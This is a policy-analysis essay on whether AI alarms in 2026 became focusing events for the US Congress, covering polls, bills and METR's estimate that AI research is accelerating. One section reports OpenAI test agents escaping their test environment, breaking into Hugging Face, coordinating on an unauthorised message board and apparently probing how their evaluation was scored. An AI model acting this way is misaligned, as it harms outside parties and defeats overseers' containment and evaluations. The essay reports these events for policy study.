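| Dolly, 23 February 1997 | Restriction on federal funding, 4 March 1997 | 9 |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Law creating NASA, 29 July 1958 | 298 |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | National Defense Education Act, 2 September 1958 | 333 |
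| Ozone hole, 16 May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | 853 |

None of these decisions except the treaty took longer than the slower American laws that followed disasters. A problem can therefore reach the agenda quickly without deaths or damage.

In all three cases, people could hear or see something that stood for the problem, and it was one step of reasoning away from a harm they already feared. They also had good reason to believe the evidence. The missile announcement, the earlier sheep and the 1974 hypothesis pointed to much the same dangers, but each lacked at least one of these features. The three cases that drew attention also each had an existing institution or an easy first measure. Antimicrobial resistance has plenty of evidence but no single image or announcement that everyone remembers, and no cheap solution.

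Three cases are too few to show how often a discovery leads to government action, and these three are famous because governments responded. It would be easy to find discoveries that led to no action. In May 1997, less than three months after the news about Dolly, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The match made headlines around the world, but governments did not respond by restricting AI.

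Attention can also speed a technology up. Sputnik led the United States to spend far more on rockets, satellites and scientific training, because Americans feared that a rival was ahead. Clinton's order left private cloning research legal. The Montreal Protocol did impose binding limits, but on established products that manufacturers expected they could replace.

Legislators may also try to promote a technology and control it at the same time. In 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research and told the programme to consider the technology's effects on society. In *Contradictory intent?*, Fisher and Mahajan (2006) argue that the law never resolved the tension between developing nanotechnology quickly and taking those effects into account.

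## What have AI alarms done to government attention so far?

Unlike Deep Blue's victory, several AI events since late 2022 have drawn reactions from governments. None of these events was a disaster like Bhopal or the Exxon Valdez spill, so the reactions show how much government attention achievements, warnings and near misses can attract.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a browser could try it, so politicians did not need a specialist to tell them what it could do. The American government still took eleven months to act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Congress passed no general law on AI safety, and Donald Trump revoked the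 order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

When ChatGPT was released, the European Union already had a draft AI law, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. Legislators then added rules for general-purpose models, and the law entered into force in August 2024.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. A week later the chip-maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. As with Sputnik, the reaction was mostly about staying ahead of a rival. States and agencies soon banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, but the episode gave American politicians a reason to want faster AI development.

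### Attention before the summer of 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI safety was already getting more attention in Washington. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, a newsletter issue from May, attributes this to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose release raised concerns about cybersecurity. American and Chinese leaders had just discussed AI safety in Beijing. The newsletter also covers possible government oversight of model releases.

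In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the November midterm elections. Only 6 per cent picked AI or data centres, while 93 per cent picked inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers.

Voters gave them little reason to think otherwise. In July, Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) reported that 29 per cent of registered voters, asked to answer in their own words, most wanted candidates to talk about economic issues, far more than named any other topic. In a survey from 6 to 12 July, Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, so neither party had much of a reputation on the subject to defend or use.

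### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment and connected to the internet, according to *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. Anthropic reported a similar scare.

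METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which in AI debates means an event that reveals a severe danger while there is still time to respond.

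The break-in meets most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It was sudden and rare, it harmed a particular company, and people could reasonably see it as a sign of worse to come. But OpenAI knew of it before the public did and could explain it in its own words. Nobody was injured, and there were few images to show. The most alarming details, about how the agents cooperated, came out weeks later in a technical report.

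In early August the government set up a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release. The timing suggests a link to the break-in, but the review may have been coming anyway, since the Center for AI Safety's May newsletter shows that oversight of model releases was under discussion two months before the break-in. AFP reports that the review's terms were still unclear in mid-September and that people in the industry doubted its force.

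The break-in also competed with other AI news from about the same time. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers it in the same issue as the open letter on pacing AI development, another letter on openly available models, and nationwide protests against data centres.

### A resignation and a call to slow down

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked there for four months, after a period at OpenAI, and gave up his Anthropic equity, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

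Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed while still working for Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another researcher, Samuel Marks, said it could happen within a few years. Their agreement made the warning much harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's complaint. Nuclear scientists had a similar effect when they joined the critics of reactor safety.

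On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Within hours, Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said they agreed.

*AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (Kurtz, 2026), a Fox News column, describes a flood of press coverage by 13 September. A day earlier, *America's great AI freakout has begun* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that worries about AI had "reached a boil" at work and at home. These are journalists' impressions, not counts of articles or searches, so they don't show how much larger the story was than the break-in.

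Political attention lasted longer than the week that a big story usually holds the public's attention. Pollsters were still asking about the warnings in late September and October, and members of Congress were still working on new bills in December. But Amodei's essay and the events of the autumn also supplied fresh news, as later events had after Sputnik. Without that news, interest might have faded much sooner.

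### Which event moved Congress?

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to Solender. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI the day after Coxon's post. On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of advanced models, Chinese access to chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. AFP reported the next day that senators had begun to investigate existential risks from AI and were working on a bipartisan bill.

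Both Solender and AFP say that Coxon set off the alarm. If the break-in alone had been enough, we would expect a similar burst of statements in July or August. The resignation was also much easier to follow than the break-in. It involved a named person who had given something up and a claim that needed no technical knowledge. Understanding the break-in required some idea of what a test environment is and why an agent should stay inside it.

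The break-in may still have had an effect. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, reported in its statement *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* that Coxon cited recent incidents in which AI systems had accessed outside computers. The group also mentioned earlier departures by researchers who had raised similar concerns. Those departures did not cause a comparable panic in Congress, which suggests that something had changed by September. The break-in is an obvious candidate because it let people connect a prediction with something that had already happened. Other candidates are the public support of current employees and the growing interest in AI since the spring.

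The congressional calendar makes the comparison even harder. Congress was in recess for part of the time between the break-in and 14 September, so members had less opportunity to respond. The election was also eight weeks further away at the time of the break-in than it was in September. Amodei's essay appeared only four days after the resignation, with no vote or hearing in between to show the effect of the resignation alone.

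Most plausibly, the resignation triggered the burst of attention and the break-in made it larger. O'Donovan's finding that accumulated experience matters more than single events fits this sequence. But this is only one case, and we can't observe what would have happened in September without the events of July.

Birkland's theory also fits the September events less well than the break-in. The public and policymakers learned of Coxon's resignation at the same time, but he chose when to resign and what to say, and Birkland's definition excludes events that one side can plan. No new harm occurred on 8 September. The resignation was a focusing event in Kingdon's looser sense, because it turned a vague worry into something people could discuss, but under Birkland's definition it would be closer to political entrepreneurship.

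### Concern

Polls in the following weeks found widespread worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey taken in late September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six per cent supported independent safety standards, even if these slowed development.

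Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll, published on 8 October, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 27 per cent thought the speed was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough.

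Much of this concern predates the alarms. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, taken almost a year before Coxon resigned. Of those surveyed, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought AI would probably become impossible to control. Quinnipiac's figure of 73 per cent doesn't show that fear grew, because Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were rather than how likely they thought the outcome was, and people can be concerned about something they think unlikely.

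Quinnipiac repeated one question in polls taken before and after the break-in, the resignation and the essay. In September, 53 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The question is about daily life, so it could miss a rise in fear of extinction, but the results give no sign that the alarms made Americans more hostile to AI in general.

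When Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. A politician who wants to respond to public concern about AI could therefore work on fraud or job losses without addressing runaway agents.

### Salience

AI came well behind other issues when people considered their votes. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, conducted from 8 to 12 October, about a month after the resignation. Respondents could name more than one issue.

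| Issue | Share who named it among the most important to their vote |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The war with Iran | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

AI therefore ranked fifth at best, 29 points behind the war. A third of the public is still a lot for an issue that, six months earlier, almost no congressional staff had expected to matter. However, the staff had only three choices and were guessing about other people.

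AI does worse in polls that make people choose between issues. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just before the election and summarised in *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026), 48 per cent of registered voters said the cost of living was the top issue in deciding their vote, 26 per cent chose democratic norms and 13 per cent chose immigration. That leaves 13 per cent, so AI was the top issue for at most about one voter in eight. In a CNBC survey quoted in Political Wire's *Corruption Is Now the Top Voter Issue* (2026), the four leading answers were corruption, food prices, democracy and petrol prices.

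Other polls also put the economy at the top. In Gallup's October survey, the top issues were the economy, health care and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In another report, 50 per cent of registered voters called the economy extremely important, and the same share said this of health care (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*). In a Pew survey, 84 per cent called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*).

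The alarm came at a bad time to win voters' attention. Fuel prices had surged since the war with Iran began in February. Inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years, and YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) found that its importance reached a new high in early October, weeks after the resignation. Eisensee and Strömberg showed that competing news can keep disaster victims from getting relief. The war and rising prices probably drew attention away from AI in a similar way, although nobody can say how AI would have ranked in a quieter year.

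Low salience weakens the pressure on politicians. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, but few would have changed their vote because of it. Herweg and colleagues describe a German government that took up unemployment when it feared losing office over the issue. Neither American party had a comparable reason to fear losing an election over AI in 2026.

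### Data centres

One AI issue, data-centre construction, did rank fairly high. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42 per cent of registered voters said that limiting it was very important or the most important issue. Gallup found that 30 per cent considered it extremely important to their vote. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72 per cent opposed building an AI data centre in their own community.

A data centre sits in a particular place and uses electricity there, so its harms fall on local people, who can easily organise. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University, quoted by EconoTimes, said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Birkland would expect this of concentrated harm. The issue also affected the House's agenda. In the week after the resignation, the only AI measure that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to a vote was a narrow bill on data centres.

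Campaigners could use data centres to bring people into the wider debate about AI, but attention to power bills might also displace attention to the models themselves. Birkland found the same problem in hearings on hurricanes, where witnesses talked about relief and not prevention.

### What Congress did

When the alarm reached Washington, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the election. Luna's proposed special session would have given members more time, but Johnson rejected it on CNN on 13 September. He said emergency regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China", and proposed that members of Congress meet with AI executives instead. The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

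The table shows how long some of the responses took, counting from Coxon's resignation.

| Response | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Luna calls for a special session | 9 September | 1 |
| Representative Ro Khanna describes a bill to ban self-improving AI | 28 September | 20 |
| United States and China begin a dialogue on AI | By 29 September | At most 21 |
| Six AI companies sign an accord with the White House | By 13 October | At most 35 |
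| California sues OpenAI over the break-in | 16 November | 69 |
| Congress passes a law on advanced AI | Not by 4 December | More than 87 |

The dates for the dialogue and the accord are the publication dates of the *AI Safety Newsletter* issues (Center for AI Safety, 2026) that reported them.

Congress has not passed a law after 87 days, but that is not strong evidence that it won't. The Oil Pollution Act and Dodd-Frank each took well over a year, even though both followed events that had already done enormous damage.

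### Were solutions ready?

Congress had many ideas but no bill close to passing. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems so that a person could shut them down. Another House bill would set a national framework for advanced models. The senators' bill would make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but it had no published text in mid-September.

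Later in September, left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act covers AI acceleration in the most depth. According to CNBC's report, as summarised in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that repeatedly improve themselves, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of advanced models, and independent auditors would work inside every leading company. Employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties.

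Khanna could describe all this 20 days after the resignation because other people had done much of the thinking. He said he had drawn on talks with METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, three non-profits that had worked on AI safety for years. In Kingdon's terms, a policy community had proposals to offer, but the softening up was far less advanced than it had been for the oil spill bill. Congress had worked on that bill for years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, while most members had never had to take a position on self-improving AI.

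AI regulation may not be as simple as Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, suggested when he told Solender it was "so straightforward" compared with the federal deficit. The proposals include a ban, a licence, a kill switch and a duty to report, and supporters of one may oppose another. Moran backs the kill switch but also wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

By December the proposals had come somewhat closer together. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, compares three major bills as of 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. But Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Trahan's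 sets no binding federal safety standards. Only one Republican backed the SAFE AI Act, and if Congress passed it, most of its measures would still take 18 months to start.

### A select committee

Responsibility for AI is spread across congressional committees on security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, which AFP says rarely act together. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary body set up for one subject, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Solender's sources thought the idea had a decent chance, although some members did not want to lose jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided.

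In November the debate turned specifically to automated AI research. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) for a committee of both chambers to address such research, because it considers the threat serious and urgent enough for decisive action.

A senior Democrat on one committee gave Solender another reason to support a select committee. This member thought Coxon was wrong, and said it would be a waste to have staff learn a lot about AI when a select committee could "do that work for me". Delegating the work would give AI a permanent place in the parallel work of Congress. But acting on the committee's recommendations would still depend on leaders taking them up, and other members might feel free to stop thinking about AI. The committee might also end up protecting the AI industry,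 as the joint committee on nuclear power did with the nuclear industry.

### Who holds the veto?

Republicans controlled both chambers in September, and their leaders decided what came to a vote. Luna's call shows that some Republicans wanted Congress to do more, but members of the majority have little influence over the calendar without the Speaker. Many Democrats told Solender that they would take the issue up in 2027 if they won a chamber. Joe Morelle of New York said it should be one of the next Congress's top priorities.

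After the election, the Center for AI Safety headlined an issue of its newsletter "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation". Supporters can cite such a result as evidence of a change in the national mood, and in Kingdon's theory, what politicians believe about that mood matters. But the result is weak evidence that voters asked for regulation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48 per cent of people who had voted or planned to said they thought of their ballot as a vote against Trump, and the cost of living came far ahead of every other issue. A candidate who supported AI regulation may have won for unrelated reasons.

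The party that controls a chamber decides which bills get hearings and votes there, but the president can veto what Congress passes. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which in practice requires many Republican votes. Until then, the bills most likely to become law are those he can accept.

Trump's position has moved a little. He and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details. An agreement with China would at least address his main objection to limits on American companies.

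### Did other venues act first?

The theory of friction predicts that institutions needing less agreement will respond sooner. The responses outside Congress broadly support this, with some complications.

The White House could reach an accord with six companies without a vote. The dialogue with China required both governments to agree, but they had been talking about AI since at least May, so the September alarm can't have been the only cause.

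The European Commission already had legal powers. According to The Next Web, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover the tests because it exempts research. Even so, the EU could build on powers its legislators had added after ChatGPT, while Congress had no such law from 2023.

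American states went to court. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit is the clearest case of the break-in causing official action. A lawsuit needs almost nobody's agreement, but this one still took four months because lawyers first have to assemble a case.

Eight other state attorneys general had sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, before the break-in and the resignation. These cases concern people whom a chatbot allegedly harmed, so counting them as a response to fears of extinction would exaggerate the September alarm's effect.

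The comparison is also slightly unfair to Congress, because asking a company questions is quicker than passing a law, whatever the subject. Comparing the same venues' responses to several AI events would give stronger evidence, but there have been too few.

### The case for restraint

Leaders who refused to hurry had some good reasons. Congress learned from Coxon's warning what he and his colleagues believed, but the warning contained no new measurement that a legislator could check. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Kurtz reports that the White House and critics in the technology industry questioned the motives behind the warnings. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and the largest companies may be able to afford regulation more easily than their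 smaller rivals. But suspicion of motives can't show whether a warning is true, and Coxon gave up money to make his.

Four working days was very little time to write a law on a subject that most members barely understood. Romano's argument against legislating in a crisis applies more strongly here than in 2008, because AI systems were not failing as banks were then. Congress also could not easily have chosen between the proposals in September, when the senators' bill had no text. By December it had three fairly detailed proposals with a common core.

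Johnson and Trump relied most on the argument about competition with China. If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese companies might catch up, and the United States would have less influence over how anyone uses the technology. DeepSeek had shown that the gap could be small. People who fear AI could accept this argument, since they might fear AI more if an authoritarian government controlled it.

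The argument that restricting AI would help rival countries is stronger against some measures than others. A long pause by one country would clearly help its rivals. Safety tests and incident reports would slow companies down much less, and a kill switch might not slow them at all. Khanna's bill tries to address the problem by asking the administration to seek enforceable agreements with China and use targeted export controls. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults considered competing with China a highly important goal for AI policy, compared with eight in ten for human control.

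Delay is also risky, and the risk depends on how quickly AI is improving. Waiting from September to January for a better bill seems reasonable if the danger is several years away, but much worse if Marks is right about the next few years. A legislator in September had no good way to tell which was true.

### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

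It is too early to measure how the announcement will affect public or congressional attention, but officials responded before the public knew. The companies told the American government first, and on 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

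The agencies could act within days because the solution already existed. American officials had published the first post-quantum standards in 2024 because of a different threat, quantum computers, and only had to tell people to adopt them sooner. Nobody had to pass a law or restrain a company. The private warning also gave officials and companies the head start that Birkland's definition rules out. They had time to decide what to publish, and their statement left out the names of the algorithms and any demonstration of the attack.

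## Would an AI acceleration produce a focusing event?

An AI acceleration is a change in the speed of research, so it could begin without any visible event. The best-documented example is at Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

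### Testing the acceleration against Birkland's definition

The acceleration at Anthropic was not sudden. METR found faster growth in test scores from October 2025 onwards, so the change had been building for about a year before the public read about it. It still surprised specialists, whom Birkland expects to be the least surprised. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, acknowledges that the group's August model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November, even on its most aggressive settings.

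Although an acceleration is uncommon, its signs are everyday news, such as AI companies releasing models and announcing record scores. People who often see such news may not notice that each improvement is coming sooner than the last.

Nobody was hurt when Anthropic's research sped up. People can reasonably call the speed-up a sign of possible greater harm, as Amodei did in his September essay. They can also call it a sign of faster medical research or higher profits, whereas nobody welcomed the Exxon Valdez spill.

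The possible harm isn't concentrated either. If an uncontrolled AI system threatened everyone, no town or occupation would have a special reason to organise. The benefits go first to a handful of companies and their investors, who are already organised.

Politicians and the public may well have learned of METR's finding at the same time, since AP (2026) reported it on the day of publication. But Anthropic had known for months, which gave it the head start that this criterion is meant to rule out.

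The acceleration therefore clearly meets only one criterion, rarity, and arguably a second, possible harm. COVID-19 also failed most of the criteria, but it dominated the agenda because it made people ill and closed schools. An acceleration would instead have to get attention through a statistic or through something it caused.

### Events that an acceleration might cause

All the events in this table would be uncommon, at least the first time. They differ on the other criteria and in what people would probably argue about afterwards.

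| Event | Sudden? | Harm | Concentrated? | Known to all at once? | Likely subject of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | Yes | Visible | Usually | Usually | The system that failed and its owner |
| Leak from a company | Yes | Possible | No | Yes, but the leaker picks the date | What the company hid |
| Striking demonstration | Yes | Possible, mixed with benefits | No | Usually | The new ability |
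| Job losses | Seldom | Visible | Sometimes | Roughly | Employment |
| Military surprise | Yes | Visible or possible | Varies | Often not | The rival country |
| Company announcement | Yes | Possible | No | The company knows first | The company's motives |

A serious accident fits the definition best. If an AI system shut down hospitals or a power grid, the victims would be identifiable and the developer could not hide the damage. But investigators might need months to establish that AI was involved, and longer to show that the developer had moved too fast to test the system properly. The developer would have an incentive to describe the accident as a fault in one model, much as Exxon blamed one captain. After a cyberattack, governments might even buy more AI, because defenders can use it too.

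A leak takes away the company's head start, and a leaked document is harder to dismiss than an employee's opinion. Strictly speaking, a leak doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the leaker can plan it.

Demonstrations of AI progress may impress mainly people who write software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, mentions AI systems that moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. These feats are evidence of a possible acceleration because much of AI research is software work. But few people who don't write software would find them frightening, and they need much more explanation than Dolly the sheep did.

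Job losses would probably raise AI's salience the most, because voters already care most about the economy. These losses would usually appear gradually in employment statistics, although a mass dismissal by one large employer would be sudden and local. The resulting laws might fund retraining or protect certain jobs without affecting AI research.

A military surprise, by contrast, would bring AI research to leaders' attention but give them a reason to speed it up. A government that sees a rival's drones defeat its own will want better drones, and it may also keep the event secret.

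A company can make its announcement more believable by giving something up. In late November Anthropic delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). But the company still decides what the public learns, and news that it is taking precautions may persuade politicians that they don't need to act.

### A number that experts dispute

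If none of these events happens, officials will encounter an acceleration as an indicator. The basic calculation is:

*speed-up = current rate of progress ÷ earlier rate of progress*

METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A speed-up of 1.9 means that a company's models used to gain, say, 10 points a year and now gain 19. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1, which would hardly be news, to 2.9, which would be alarming.

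When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to such tests than its rivals' are.

The ratio also doesn't show what caused the speed-up, since a company can go faster by buying more chips or hiring more people. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that growth in computing power is not the explanation, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

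"Twice as fast" can also mean several things. An engineer who writes code twice as fast does not double the company's progress, because experiments still need time and computing power. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's findings into a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up, and stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

Statements by company leaders don't settle the question. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) a major factor in its growing capabilities.

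His remark doesn't show whether research has become faster, or by how much. AI might do much of the work while progress stays steady, if the remaining problems are getting harder. METR studied a different company, so a legislator who read both accounts still wouldn't know whether AI research in general was accelerating.

Forecasters were also slow to recognise the change. They measure progress against *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75 per cent in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. By 10 November the group believed that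 the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. It now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. An official who followed these forecasts would have found little cause for alarm before November.

One of the August methods suggests why an acceleration is easy to miss. It starts from *uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI, and estimates how long *uplift − 1*, the part that AI adds, takes to double. If that part starts at 0.1 and doubles every six months, uplift goes from 1.1 to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6 over two years. The doubling time stays the same throughout, but for the first year most people would see only a modest improvement in office software.

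Commentators disagree about what comes next, which gives busy politicians a respectable reason to wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, took the sceptical side in September, before METR's report. Genewein and colleagues point out that friction usually slows such growth long before it becomes extreme, but nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

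### How secrecy delays a response

Anthropic's public report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

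The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to doubling. This matters because people may react more to milestones than to steady increases, as DeLeo and colleagues suggested about COVID-19 deaths. Doubling is an obvious milestone, so the step from 1.97 to 2 could matter far more politically than technically.

METR's report gave the public its conclusion but left out a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it did so to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

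Officials may hear more in private, but a senator can't quote a confidential briefing in a speech. Only published evidence creates *common knowledge*, meaning that people know something and know that everyone else knows it.

The public may also see few new products while research is moving fastest. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that companies would release few models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather spend the resources on speeding it up. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that judging progress from public evidence could take longer if companies don't quickly release their most powerful systems.

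A law requiring disclosure could shorten the delay if it covered models that companies use only internally. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. But the agreement covers only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about the systems doing the research.

Companies could report on a fixed schedule the speed-up and the share of research tasks that AI performs, so they couldn't choose a convenient moment. This seems feasible, since Lifland and colleagues say Anthropic has already published a graph of how far it has automated its research tasks. Genewein and colleagues call tracking such indicators a relatively modest measure that might bring disproportionate benefits. To avoid helping competitors, companies could give a regulator the full figures and publish only a range.

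Outside evaluators could check the reports. In September Amodei offered to let an independent team work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as an employee, according to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破* (2026). But a company can withdraw a voluntary offer, and a legal duty would also apply to competitors that never made one.

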